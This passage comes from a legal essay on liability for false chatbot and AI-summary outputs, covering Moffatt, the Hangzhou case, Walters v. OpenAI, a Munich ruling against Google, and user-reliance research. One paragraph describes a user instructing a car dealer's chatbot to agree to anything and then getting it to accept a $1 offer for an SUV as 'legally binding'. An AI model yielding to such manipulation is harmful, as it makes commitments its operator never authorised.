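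Hedley (2024), who started the mailing-list discussion, called *Moffatt* a low-level decision that analysed the problem only superficially. Wong, in *Chatbots duty of care*, notes that the tribunal cited no authority for the duty of care it found, though the decision seemed to him the only one directly on point. Air Canada also defended itself badly, relying on the terms of its tariff without producing them. A company that brought its contract, its test results and an expert could probably have made the case much closer.

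### The invented campus in Hangzhou

Liang, who sued over the non-existent university campus, lost on nearly every point that Moffatt won. The Hangzhou Internet Court announced on 29 December 2025 that its judgment had taken effect and that neither side had appealed. The fullest account is *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026), in the Zhejiang legal newspaper 浙江法治报.

Liang first based the claim on the chatbot's promise of 100,000 yuan. The court held that an AI system, which has no legal personality, cannot make a binding declaration for itself or as the company's agent, representative or messenger. The company had not used the model as a tool for making such an offer and had never indicated that it would be bound by the model's output. The court added that neither ordinary social understanding nor business practice yet gave users good reason to rely on a randomly generated promise.

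This last reason is persuasive and compatible with *Moffatt*. Air Canada did offer bereavement fares, and its chatbot was there to explain things like that, whereas people don't expect a chatbot company to pay 100,000 yuan for a wrong address. But if software could never convey a company's position, an airline could put a chatbot in its customer service department and disown every answer. The court avoided that result only by leaving room for cases in which a company does use the model to express its intentions.

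Liang also argued that the false information had harmed him, alleging a lost chance to apply to the university and the costs of checking the facts and pursuing the claim. These were purely economic losses, so the court would not infer wrongdoing from the loss itself and asked whether the company had broken a duty of care. It described a strict duty to screen out illegal content, a duty to warn users prominently that answers may be wrong, and a duty to use the industry's usual methods of improving accuracy. The court found no fault. The company had put notices on its welcome page, in its user agreement and in the chat interface, and had connected the model to a search system that retrieves documents before the model answers.

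Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University commenting on the judgment for the newspaper, explained that a provider is at fault if its system generates illegal content. For accuracy, the provider only has to use reasonable methods, so a false answer does not by itself prove fault. According to the law firm King & Wood Mallesons, in *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026), the court expected those methods to at least match the market average, and to exceed it in services such as health care, counselling and emotional companionship. The market average is a loose standard for general chatbots, because leading models differ more than tenfold in how often they guess.

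The claim also failed on harm and causation. Liang produced no evidence of any of the losses he alleged, and the court found that the false information had not materially affected his decision about the application.

Evidence of reliance would not have won him the case, however. The imagined family who wasted 6,000 yuan on a room near the supposed campus could have proved belief, action and loss, but would still have lost the case in Hangzhou, because the same notices and search system would have shown that the company took care. Under this kind of fault rule, even the most sympathetic user gets nothing if the company's methods were normal for the industry.

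### When an output counts as the company's statement

England has no comparable judgment yet. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers and industry figures backed by the Ministry of Justice, published *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. This legal statement, drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, sets out how English courts would probably decide such cases. It does not bind judges, but courts and practitioners have widely cited the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities, according to *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* by Whittaker, who belonged to the expert group.

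An employer is liable for an employee's wrongs because the employee is a person who can commit them. The taskforce concluded that this kind of liability cannot apply to an AI system, so a claimant must show that the false output was legally a company's own statement. Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that no English authority decides whether an AI system can make a statement on a person's behalf.

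The taskforce suggested that a company would be responsible if it presented the chatbot as communicating on its behalf, or if it represented, even implicitly, that the chatbot's statements were correct. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* gives the example of a business website. The business may be representing that everything on the site, including a chatbot, has its authority, and a court would then probably treat the chatbot's answers as the business's own. Air Canada would therefore probably lose this argument in England too.

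A company can also adopt a statement after a system generates it. If a passenger had read the chatbot's refund rule to an airline employee and the employee had confirmed it, the airline could hardly have claimed that the rule came only from the software.

A person who merely passes something on as AI output, without knowing or believing anything about it, is probably not responsible for its accuracy. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the taskforce applied similar reasoning to developers and thought that the developer of a model, or of an application built on one, was unlikely to be "making a statement" to the chatbot's users. A provider is less likely to count as the speaker if it clearly labels the output as AI-generated and says that nobody reviews it.

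If English courts agree, the woman with the heater would probably lose her misrepresentation claim against the developer of a general chatbot before the court considered whether she believed the answer. If a chatbot on a heater shop's website gave the same answer, it would be the shop's statement. One reason to treat them differently is that the shop has invited her to trust it about heaters and knows more about them than she does. But the developer is usually better able to reduce the error rate, and the shop may be unable to recover its loss from the developer.

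The taskforce left one way around this. A provider may still make implied representations about how it developed or tested its system, or about the system's accuracy. If a developer advertises its assistant as dependable on tax, the advertisement is the developer's own statement. But the user would have to prove that she relied on the advertisement as well as on the answer, and few people can say which advertisement persuaded them to use a chatbot.

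To assess fault, the taskforce would look for carelessness in the system's design, testing and deployment, not in the output itself. This is closer to the Hangzhou court's approach than to *Moffatt*, and it means claimants will need documents that only companies have. A customer who was misled into a contract has an easier claim under England's Misrepresentation Act 1967, because the other party must then prove it reasonably believed the statement was true. Air Canada could not have proved that, because it knew its own refund policy.

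The Act applies only when the false statement comes from the other party or its agent, and Young (2026), in *When chatbots mislead*, describes misrepresentation in English contract law the same way. Courts would therefore first have to decide whether the chatbot spoke for the company. Morgan (2026), in *Who pays when AI gets it wrong?*, notes that the taskforce left out how the law on forming contracts applies to AI, so the taskforce's statement does not settle whether a promise like the one in Hangzhou could bind a company in England.

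### Reliance when the company lied

The tort of deceit covers statements that the speaker intends someone to act on and either knows to be false or makes without caring whether they are true. Fault is harder to prove than in negligence, especially when no person wrote the words. The taskforce thought that deceit did not require a person to have reviewed the particular output, but did require enough human involvement in the system's objectives, limits or deployment. A shop that instructs its chatbot to describe every item as the last in stock has chosen to deceive customers, even if no employee reads the conversations. A developer that knows its model is wrong 5% of the time has not chosen any particular falsehood, and a claimant would struggle to show that it was indifferent to the truth if it was also spending money to reduce the error rate.

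Reliance is easier to prove when the defendant lied deliberately. Under the Restatement (Second) of Torts, the victim of a deliberate lie does not normally have to investigate. For example, a buyer may rely on a seller's word that land carries no mortgage, even if the office that records mortgages is across the street. The US Supreme Court used that example in Field v. Mans (1995), a case about debts that a bankrupt had incurred by fraud. The rule does not protect someone who relies on an obvious falsehood, such as a person who buys a horse as sound after being shown that it has only one eye. If Air Canada had deliberately misstated its policy to sell tickets, the link to the correct page would have been no defence.

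English courts have gone further and allowed a claim by someone who doubted the lie. In Zurich Insurance v Hayward (2016), an insurer paid about £135,000 to settle an injury claim it suspected was exaggerated, because it feared a judge would believe the claimant. Neighbours later revealed that he had recovered long before. The UK Supreme Court let the insurer undo the settlement because the lie had influenced what it paid. Many people similarly half trust a chatbot's answer and act on it because checking takes time. That degree of reliance may be enough in a deceit case. In a negligence case, the company will use the user's doubt to argue that they did not really rely on the answer or should have looked further.

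### What the requirement achieves

Requiring reliance limits damages to people whom a falsehood harmed. Suppose 100,000 people read a wrong refund rule from an airline's chatbot. Most book nothing or would have booked anyway, but 2,000 buy tickets because of it and lose $300 each. Under the ordinary reliance rule, the airline owes at most $600,000. If the law instead gave $100 to everyone who read the answer, the airline would owe $10 million, and 98% of the people it paid would have lost nothing.

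The requirement also defeats claims by users who trick a chatbot into making a false statement or promise. Wong points out that people can manipulate chatbots into surprising statements, and some do it for fun. In December 2023, a man told a California Chevrolet dealer's chatbot to agree with anything the customer said, then offered it one dollar for a large sport utility vehicle. The chatbot accepted and described the deal as legally binding. If every false or foolish output created a debt, many people would try to extract such promises. Requiring claimants to have reasonably believed the statement and lost something because of it removes that incentive.

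Another argument for the reliance requirement applies mainly to general chatbots. A developer earns only a small part of the value that its correct answers have for users, and may earn nothing from people who use the free version. If it had to pay for every consequence of every wrong answer, it might do best to refuse questions that it would answer correctly 95% of the time. Requiring reliance reduces that pressure while keeping liability for the clearest harms. This is a good reason to be cautious about holding free general services liable, but a weaker one for an airline that puts a chatbot on its website to save money on staff and sell tickets.

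### Claims that the requirement keeps out

The airline in the refund example would owe $600,000 if all 2,000 passengers sued, but very few would. Moffatt waited 15 months from the first booking for a decision. If a similar passenger expects an even chance of winning $650, must pay a $125 fee that the airline refunds only if the passenger wins, and needs 20 hours to collect documents and write submissions, the average gain is about $262, or roughly $13 an hour. The prospects are worse against the developer of a general chatbot, and Wong finds it hard to see why an individual would sue OpenAI without the support of an organised campaign.

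If ten of the 2,000 passengers sue and win, the airline pays $3,000 for losses of $600,000. A $20,000 test of the chatbot that would have prevented all the losses is a poor investment, at least if the airline considers only lawsuits. Bad publicity can change the calculation, and Air Canada got a great deal of it over $812, but newspapers are unlikely to cover the hundredth case of this kind. Small cases also do little to clarify the law for later claimants. Small claims courts in the United States do not typically issue written opinions, according to Travel Market Report's *A Legal Analysis of the Air Canada A.I. Chatbot Decision*, so a claimant like Moffatt could win there without setting a precedent.

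Users who were misled into doing nothing have a harder time proving reliance than those who bought something. For example, a tenant might ask a chatbot about a $4,000 housing grant, be wrongly told that only people over 60 qualify, and not apply. When she learns the truth a year later, the deadline has passed. She must prove that she would otherwise have applied on time and received the grant. In Moffatt's case, the main evidence of reliance was a screenshot, the bookings and a prompt refund application, and the tenant has at most a screenshot.

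Reliance can be even harder to prove when the output omits something. Suppose a man asks a chatbot which papers he needs to take his dog abroad, and it gives him an accurate list that leaves out the rabies certificate. Border officials turn him back. Courts can treat a half-truth as a misleading statement, but he must also show that he took the list to be complete. People rarely put such an assumption into words, and the chat log contains only his question and the list. American securities law sometimes presumes reliance on an omission because of this difficulty, but ordinary misrepresentation law generally does not.

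Suing as a group would solve the cost problem if each member did not have to prove reliance. American federal courts allow a class action for damages only if the members' shared questions outweigh their individual ones. In Castano v. American Tobacco (1996), a federal appeals court broke up a nationwide class of smokers, partly because each smoker's reliance on the tobacco companies' statements would be in dispute. The committee that drafted the modern class action rule had warned in 1966 that a fraud case may be unsuitable for a class action if the statements, or the degree of reliance, varied materially from person to person. Chatbot users receive different statements, unlike readers of the same misleading brochure, who differ only in their reliance.

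The variation in the answers is now the easier of the two problems to handle. A company that keeps its chat logs could have a language model sort 400,000 conversations in an afternoon and list the customers who were told the wrong fee. That would identify everyone who saw the falsehood, but not who believed it. A few customers will have typed something like "great, I'll take that plan", but most will have closed the window without replying.

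## Disclaimers, checking and shared fault

Even if a user proves that she believed a chatbot's answer and acted on it, the company can respond that it warned her not to trust the answer. Nearly every general chatbot displays a warning near the text box that it can make mistakes, and the terms of use repeat the warning in more detail. Depending on the legal rule, this warning can defeat the claim, reduce the damages, or have no effect.

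Courts can also use the same warning for different purposes. The Hangzhou court treated it as evidence that the company had taken care. A court could instead use it to decide that no sensible reader would take the output as fact, or that the user was careless not to check.

English courts have already ruled on disclaimers by bankers and surveyors. In Hedley Byrne v Heller (1964), an advertising agency inquired about a client's finances, and the client's bank sent a favourable reply marked "without responsibility". The client's business failed, the agency lost about £17,000, and the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the disclaimer defeated the claim. In Smith v Eric S Bush (1990), a surveyor valuing a modest house for a mortgage lender missed an unsupported chimney, which later fell through the roof. The buyer had received his report with a disclaimer and advice to get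 her own survey. The Lords held that the disclaimer did not protect the surveyor, because a 1977 statute requires such notices to be reasonable and surveyors knew that most buyers of cheap houses relied on the lender's valuation. So whether a warning protects a company can depend on who receives it and whether the company knows that people ignore it.

### Walters v. OpenAI

Mark Walters hosts two American radio programmes about gun rights. On 3 May 2023 his friend Frederick Riehl, who edits a gun news site, asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, had just filed against Washington State's attorney general. The fullest account of the conversation is OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024), which gives OpenAI's side.

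Riehl sat on the foundation's board and had its press release, which linked to the complaint. He pasted parts of the complaint into ChatGPT and got an accurate summary. Then he opened a new conversation and supplied only the web address. He received a reply that the model had no internet access and could not read documents. He entered the address again and got a summary of a different lawsuit, about embezzlement by an unnamed treasurer of the foundation. A third attempt produced a summary that named the treasurer as Mark Walters, who had never held that post and had nothing to do with the case.

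Riehl searched for news of the accusation and found none. He looked up the case number in the output and found that it belonged to an unrelated case. He then phoned the head of the foundation, who told him the story was made up. This took about ninety minutes, and he published nothing. The next day he and Walters both entered the same prompts and could not reproduce the error.

In May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial, on three grounds set out in Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025). Under Georgia law a statement is defamatory only if people could reasonably understand it as describing actual facts, and the judge found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have understood the output that way. A line below the text box warned of inaccurate information about "people, places, or facts", the terms of use repeated the warning, and ChatGPT had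 just displayed a message that it could not open the document. Riehl had also seen ChatGPT produce fiction before, and he did not believe the output.

That last finding is a little too simple. OpenAI concedes in a footnote that Riehl testified he at one point suspected the output described another lawsuit against Walters, drawn from non-public files. OpenAI argued that no reasonable user would read it that way. Perhaps so, but Riehl did search for the accusation online, as people do with claims they think might be true. He could also settle the matter by phoning the one man certain to know, which most readers of a false accusation can't do.

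The other grounds had little to do with what Riehl thought. Walters offered no evidence of what a careful developer would have done, while OpenAI's expert testified without contradiction that the company led the industry in reducing errors. Walters argued that releasing a system known to make things up was negligent in itself. According to *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, the judge answered that this would amount to strict liability. The judge also treated OpenAI's warnings as evidence of care. Finally, Walters admitted that the output had not harmed him, and he had never asked for a correction.

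Either of these other grounds would have ended the case, so the court did not need its ruling on disclaimers to decide it. A Georgia trial court's decision also does not bind other courts. Goldman's blog therefore draws only limited lessons from the case, but points out that if disclaimers are enough to defeat a defamation claim, no claim of this kind can succeed. Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* lists four facts that the judge stressed: the terms of use contained a warning, so did the reply about the unreadable document, Riehl had the real complaint, and he quickly recognised the error. The decision does not show what effect a disclaimer has when the reader lacks the last two advantages.

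An American Enterprise Institute (AEI) commentary defends the result as good policy because it encourages companies to warn users and reduce errors, and journalists to verify what they publish. The point about journalists is sound, but the point about companies conflates warning users with reducing errors. If a disclaimer is enough, a company can satisfy the law with one sentence that costs nothing. The pressure to reduce errors comes from the negligence ground, where OpenAI had to show what it had done to reduce them.

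### The Munich ruling

In January 2026 somebody typed the name of a German publisher's online shop into Google, and autocomplete suggested the German word for "scam" as the next term. The AI summary that followed began with "Yes", described the shop as known for dubious practices, listed the features of the supposed scam and advised readers what to do about it. The accusations included "subscription traps", in PPC Land's translation of the judgment. The summary also linked the publisher to companies it had no connection with, and its first source was a law firm's warning about a different business.

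The publisher's lawyers complained by e-mail on 2 February. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that address and directed them to a web form, which they filled in. A similar text was still appearing on 10 February. Two weeks later Google asked for more information. The summaries eventually changed, and a newer one included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious firm.

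LG München I, one of Munich's two regional courts, ordered Google to stop making untrue and damaging statements in an AI summary (case 26 O 869/26, 2026). German law lets the victim of such a statement demand this without proving fault. Operators of ordinary search engines have a privilege under which they need to act only after someone points out an obvious violation. The court held that this privilege did not cover the AI summary because the summary was Google's own statement. It evaluated the search results in its own words and under its own headings, and some of its claims appeared on none of the linked pages.

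Google argued that users could check the summary against the linked sources, and knew they had to because nobody should trust AI output blindly. The court was willing to assume that this might be true, but held that it made no difference. Speakers do not normally escape liability for a statement just because readers could disprove it with more research. Under German press law, a newspaper is likewise liable for a false front-page headline that makes complete sense on its own, even if the article inside corrects it, because many people read only the headline. The AI summary also made complete sense on its own. It contained no hint that it might be unreliable, so users had no reason to check it.

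The judges added that the feature would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for it if everyone treated it as unreliable and opened every link. This is a fair criticism of a company that offers summaries as a substitute for reading, but the argument is weaker than it seems, because a summary that is wrong one time in ten can still save time if it leads readers to the right four pages.

It is less clear how the court would have treated a prominent warning. The summary was labelled as AI-generated, and a small menu beside it opened a box with further explanations, but the judges gave neither any weight. Google could now put a plain sentence about errors at the top of each summary and argue that the "no hint" finding no longer applies, but the court's reasoning about headlines would still be an obstacle.

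The order covers most of the statements the publisher complained of, and each breach can bring a fine of up to €250,000. The publisher and its subsidiary did not ask for damages and received none. Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable When* (2026) reported in June that Google would appeal. Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, sees the ruling as part of a trend, since courts in Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm have accepted similar liability under different statutes. The Hamm case, about the medical practice's chatbot, can go to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which may soon review the reasoning.

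### How far facts and law explain the two results

| | Walters, Georgia | Publisher, Munich |
|---|---|---|
| Who read the output | One journalist who had the real complaint | Anyone who searched for the shop |
| Warnings | Below the text box, in the terms, and a reply that the document was unreadable | An AI label, with explanations behind a menu |
| Complaint before the suit | None | Twice on 2 February |
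| Whose understanding counts | A reasonable reader in Riehl's position | A sensible and unprejudiced public |
| Fault | Required | Not required |
| Remedy | Damages | An order to stop |

If the publisher had sued in Georgia, it would probably have got past the first ground on which Walters lost, because ordinary searchers had neither a court complaint to check against nor a warning that the system could not read its source. But it would also have needed evidence of negligence, and of lost sales if it wanted compensation. It would probably have lost on the evidence it brought to Munich, although Google's slow response to the complaints would have helped it show fault.

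If Walters had sued in the Munich court, he would not have needed to prove fault or loss. The judges would have asked how a sensible public would understand the output, given the context its recipient could see, including the reply about the unreadable document. He might have lost there too, but his failure to reproduce the error would not have settled the matter, since the court saw a risk of repetition even after Google's summaries had changed.

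The different outcomes therefore come mostly from the law on fault and damage, and much of the difference over disclaimers comes from who the readers were. The remaining disagreement is over a reader's general awareness that chatbots make mistakes, which the Georgia judge counted in the developer's favour and the Munich judges thought irrelevant. Inforrm, a British media law blog, doubts that the Georgia approach will remain persuasive as AI becomes more accurate and people trust it more. It also notes that Walters would have struggled in England, because a claimant there must show serious harm to reputation and the only reader did not believe the story.

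The Munich view seems right for this kind of claim, though for a reason neither court relied on. Neither Walters nor the publisher was in a position to check the output. The warnings were addressed to Riehl and to people searching on Google, and the person a falsehood is about is hardly at fault when a careless reader ignores them. The company's argument is much stronger when the misled user is the claimant, as with Moffatt and the unread link.

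### What people do with AI answers

How much weight a disclaimer or a user's failure to check should carry depends partly on what ordinary users do, and experiments on this have had fairly consistent results. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 American adults eight factual questions each, with answers from a fictional AI model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Some answers appeared alone, some with a paragraph of explanation, some with three clickable sources, and some with both. Participants then gave their own final answers.

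| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree whether or not the answer was true. Sources helped them a little to tell true answers from false ones. With a bare answer, people agreed more often when it was wrong, because the researchers kept only questions that fewer than half of a test group had answered correctly, so many participants would have picked the wrong answer unaided. Agreement therefore overstates reliance. A better measure is how much the share of people choosing the true answer rose when Theta was right rather than wrong. With bare answers, that share rose from 21.8% to 67.2%, or 45 points. With explanations, it rose by 61 points.

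The figures on checking are worse for companies that rely on users to check. Participants clicked at least one source in only 22% to 28% of the tasks that offered any, although the sources were real and mostly accurate. They clicked about as often when Theta was right as when it was wrong (28.2% and 27.9% for answers without an explanation), so false answers don't seem to have prompted them to check. The questions were trivia from children's books of odd facts, and people may well be more careful with a mortgage or a medicine. Kim and colleagues also found that people agreed less with wrong answers when the explanations contradicted themselves, so readers notice some defects.

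People seem no more careful outside the laboratory. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that they clicked a link inside a Google AI summary in about 1% of visits to pages that had one. Many of those searches needed no checking, but a legal rule that required ordinary searchers to open the sources would require something they rarely do.

Experiments on health and legal advice had similar results. Shekar and colleagues (*People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, 2025) showed 300 people medical answers written by doctors or generated by AI. Participants rated AI answers that physicians had marked as inaccurate about as highly as the doctors' answers, and many said they would follow the inaccurate advice. Schneiders and colleagues (*Objection Overruled!*, 2025) found that people who did not know the source were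 more willing to act on legal advice from a model than from a lawyer. Their study did not focus on false advice, so it shows how persuasive AI legal advice can be, but not how often people act on errors.

The most useful experiment on warnings is *To Rely or Not to Rely?* by Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025). Its 400 participants answered logic questions from the American law school admission test or estimated quantities in pictures, then saw a model's advice and could change their answers. The researchers tested three changes to the advice, one of which was a disclaimer. The changes made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but generally did not make them better at deciding when to follow it. A general warning does not indicate whether a particular answer is wrong, so the reader can mainly use it to trust every answer a little less.

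### When failing to check is careless

Negligence law does not require precautions that cost more than they save, so a user need not check every answer. Suppose 5% of a chatbot's answers on household purchases are wrong. If a wrong answer would waste the $400 a user spends on a heater, her expected loss from relying on the answer unchecked is $20. Spending ten minutes looking for the manufacturer's instructions costs perhaps $3 of her time, so she should check. If a wrong answer about a phone plan would cost her $36 over a year, the expected loss is only $1.80, and the same ten minutes are not worth spending.

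However, the user seldom knows the 5% figure. Error rates vary widely by subject, and the developer can measure them, but a line such as "can make mistakes" gives the user the same warning about capital cities as about drug doses. Companies can also often check an answer with less effort than their customers can. If 2,000 passengers each spent five minutes verifying an airline chatbot's refund rule, they would spend about 167 hours on a check that an employee could do once.

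These points suggest that a court should call a user careless when the stakes were high enough to justify checking, reliable information was easy to find, and something about the answer or the warning gave her reason to doubt it. A question about a gas heater meets the first two conditions, but an ordinary disclaimer gives her little reason to doubt the answer.

### Three ways to count a user's carelessness

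When a court finds both sides at fault, compensation depends on the system in force. Under a total bar, also called contributory negligence, a claimant with any fault gets nothing. Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina and Virginia still use this rule. Under pure reduction, used in California and New York, the court subtracts the claimant's percentage of fault and awards the rest. Many states combine the two, reducing damages when the claimant's fault is below a threshold and awarding nothing above it. Georgia's threshold is 50%.

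Suppose a user loses $100,000 by acting on a false answer about a tax deadline that she could have checked on a government website.

| Rule | User 30% at fault | User 55% at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Total bar | $0 | $0 |
| Bar at 50% | $70,000 | $0 |
| Pure reduction | $70,000 | $45,000 |

Under the total bar, a slightly careless user recovers nothing, just like one who was mostly to blame. The bar at 50% is milder, but a single percentage point can eliminate the award. On a $100,000 loss, a user 49% at fault receives $51,000 and a user 50% at fault receives nothing, although no jury can measure carelessness that precisely. Pure reduction avoids this sudden drop, but even a user who ignored every sign of trouble receives something, and a company may have to fight such a case in court over a small sum.

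A state's general rule on shared fault may matter less for misleading statements than it appears to. Section 552A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts denies recovery for financial loss to anyone who was negligent in relying on a careless misrepresentation. Where courts follow it, a claimant whose reliance was unjustified recovers nothing, even in a state that otherwise only reduces damages. Florida's Supreme Court instead held in Gilchrist Timber v. ITT Rayonier (1997) that a jury should divide the fault where a land buyer had trusted an appraisal that described the zoning wrongly and had not checked it with the authorities. The difference also affects the burden of proof, because the claimant has to show that her reliance was justified, whereas the defendant normally has to prove that the claimant was at fault.

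### Where mock jurors put the blame

Jurors often set the percentages, and in AI cases some of them want to blame a party that cannot pay. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, recruited 199 Americans online and gave each of them two of four short cases in which generative AI contributed to an unintentional harm. The cases involved a faked kidnapping, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business data. Participants divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the user, the deployer and the AI system. The researchers then told them that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three. Finally, participants learned the rules on compensation, and a calculator converted their percentages into dollars.

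Of the 190 participants who passed a comprehension check on both cases, 69 (36%) gave the AI system some of the blame in at least one. Participants blamed it at least partly in 97 of the 389 usable answers, and much more often in the manuscript and data cases, where the researchers had given the deployer a causal role.

Where that blame went depends on how it is measured. Three participants each first assigned 10% to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. When the AI was removed, one participant moved its entire 15% to the deployer, leaving the victim at 10%. Another raised every remaining share in proportion, putting the victim at 12%. The third put the victim at 25% and lowered the deployer to 30%. If damages are reduced only in proportion to the victim's share, the victim would be entitled to $90,000, $88,000 or $75,000 of a $100,000 loss.

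If the deployer should absorb all of the AI's share, some of it went elsewhere in 71 of the 97 answers (73%). Only the victim's share rose in 23 of them, only the user's in 31, and both in 17. If the AI's share can instead be divided among the other parties in proportion to their own shares, as American courts usually do when a party cannot pay, the figure falls to 26 of 95 answers (27%). The victim's share rose beyond its proportional level in only 13 of those. The lower figure is the better evidence of a bias against victims and users, and the higher one shows what happens if a jury gets no instruction about who is at fault for the system's errors.

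In these cases the user and the victim were different people. A user who sues over a false answer is both, so any blame shifted to either would reduce her compensation. We can only guess whether jurors would behave the same way in her case, which the researchers did not test. The participants also worked alone, without deliberating as a jury.

The weight-loss case comes closest to a dispute about disclaimers. A user gave an AI-generated diet plan to a friend with kidney problems, who ignored the plan's advice to see a doctor. Once the AI was excluded, participants assigned the friend 64.3% of the fault on average, although the researchers had written the case to suggest about 50%. At that share, he would recover about $35,700 for a $100,000 injury if damages were reduced in proportion to his fault, and nothing if recovery were barred at 50% fault. Jurors seem to give a specific warning a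 lot of weight once the harm has happened.

Participants rarely changed their findings to avoid a harsh rule. Only 10 of 258 answers crossed a threshold after participants learned that one existed, compared with 3 of 131 in the control group. One participant lowered the victim's share of the blame from 50% to 49%, just below the threshold, and gave practically the same explanation. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that lawmakers could safely make careless deployers and careless users of generative AI jointly liable, so that the victim can collect the full award from whichever can pay. That would help the victim when the user has no money but, as the researchers acknowledge, not when the blame moves to the victim.

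### Drafting options

The simplest provision makes a clear general disclaimer a complete defence. Companies could then predict their liability, and free services could answer difficult questions without having to cover the cost of every error. But every major service already has such a disclaimer, so the provision would abolish most claims, though it appears only to limit them. It is easiest to justify between businesses that can negotiate, as in Hedley Byrne, and hardest to justify for household users, because the company knows that most of them will not check the output.

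At the other extreme, a legislature could provide that no warning ever counts. This is a good rule for bystanders and the subjects of false outputs, but it goes too far for users. Someone who reads "I could not open this document, so the following is a guess" and then wires $100,000 based on that guess has knowingly taken the risk. If such warnings never count, companies also have less reason to build systems that give them.

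A middle course weighs a warning by how much information it gives the user about the particular answer she received. Ignoring a standing disclaimer under the text box would not count as fault on her part. A warning attached to the answer itself, about a missing source or low confidence, could reduce her damages, or defeat her claim if she plainly ignored it. Riehl's case would come out the same way, since the system had told him that it could not read the complaint. This approach would reward developers whose systems flag uncertainty when it matters. Its weakness is that companies may attach a specific-looking warning to every answer, and courts would then have to decide whether the warnings identified wrong answers any better than chance. Test data could settle that, if claimants can obtain it.

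The provision also needs a rule for how much to reduce damages when a user fails to check. Pure reduction fits best with evidence that most people don't check, because it lets a jury lower the award for that lapse without defeating the claim. A statute could say that failure to check bears on shared fault, not justifiable reliance, which would displace section 552A and require the company to prove that the user was careless. Opponents can fairly reply that this would send more small disputes to trial. A fixed maximum deduction, such as 30% where the user had no specific reason to doubt the answer, would make settlements easier but overpay some very careless users.

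Under any percentage rule, a short jury instruction could address the blame that mock jurors assigned to the machine. It would tell jurors to count the system's errors as the deployer's conduct when dividing fault, much as the law adds an employee's share to the employer's. But a deployer who took every reasonable precaution would then be at fault for an error nobody could have prevented, which is in effect strict liability. The instruction should therefore apply only after the jury has found that the deployer itself was careless.

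## Presuming reliance, as securities law does

The rules on disclaimers and shared fault apply to one user at a time. When harm is spread across many users, courts seldom reach those rules, because proving each person's reliance costs too much. American investors faced the same problem decades ago, and the Supreme Court responded with two presumptions of reliance, which a defendant can try to disprove.

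Both presumptions belong to Rule 10b-5, the main federal rule against securities fraud. In *Halliburton Co. v. Erica P. John Fund, Inc.* (2014), the U.S. Supreme Court listed six things an investor must prove: a material falsehood or omission, an intent to deceive (which lower courts generally take to include recklessness), a connection with buying or selling securities, reliance, a financial loss, and loss causation, meaning that the falsehood caused the loss. The presumptions replace only direct proof of reliance. An accidental chatbot error would seldom violate Rule 10b-5, since nobody intended to deceive, so the main question for AI is whether similar presumptions could work under other laws.

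### Silence by someone with a duty to speak

Affiliated Ute Citizens v. United States (1972) concerned shares owned by members of the Ute tribe in Utah. After Congress divided the tribe's property, a new corporation held one group's interest in the oil, gas and minerals under the reservation, and each of the group's 490 members received ten shares. Gale and Haslem, two employees of the bank that handled share transfers, built up a market for the shares among non-Indians. They solicited orders from these buyers, took commissions and gratuities from them, and bought some of the shares themselves. They did not tell the sellers that they profited from the sales or that the shares sold for more in that market.

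The appeals court would not find a violation without evidence that the sellers had relied on a false statement, but the U.S. Supreme Court disagreed. In a case that mainly involved a failure to disclose, it held that "positive proof of reliance is not a prerequisite to recovery." It was enough that the men had a duty to disclose the facts and that a reasonable investor might have thought them important. Without this rule, a seller would have to prove what she would have done if someone had told her the truth, and the man whose chatbot left the rabies certificate off his list has the same difficulty.

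The presumption did not help the sellers prove how much they had lost. They argued for about $28,000 a share, based largely on what the oil shale might one day be worth. The Court called this speculative and accepted the trial judge's value of $1,500.

Since every lie also conceals the truth, investors have an incentive to describe ordinary lies as omissions to avoid proving reliance. Courts have resisted this. In Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners (2024), the Supreme Court held that silence violates Rule 10b-5's ban on misleading statements only if it makes something the company did say misleading. In August 2025 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, set aside class certification for investors in FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility involved in a bribery scandal. It held that their case was mainly about misleading statements, so they could not use the presumption of reliance for omissions.

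### Falsehoods that reach investors through a price

Basic Incorporated made heat-resistant materials for the steel industry. From 1976 its officers discussed a merger with Combustion Engineering, and in 1977 and 1978 Basic publicly denied three times that it was negotiating. In December 1978 it accepted an offer of $46 a share. Shareholders who had sold in the meantime sued, alleging that the denials had kept the price too low.

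Few of the shareholders who sued in *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* (1988) could have shown that they had read the company's denials of merger talks and sold because of them. The U.S. Supreme Court let them use the fraud-on-the-market theory instead. In a well-developed stock market, professional traders study what companies announce, and their trading moves the price. A false announcement therefore affects the price for everyone, including people who never heard of it. An investor who trades at the market price relies on that price, and so indirectly on the announcement.

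To use the presumption, as the Court restated it in *Halliburton*, an investor must show that:

1. the false statements were public;
2. they were material;
3. the shares traded in an efficient market, one whose prices respond to public information;
4. the investor traded after the falsehood and before the truth came out.

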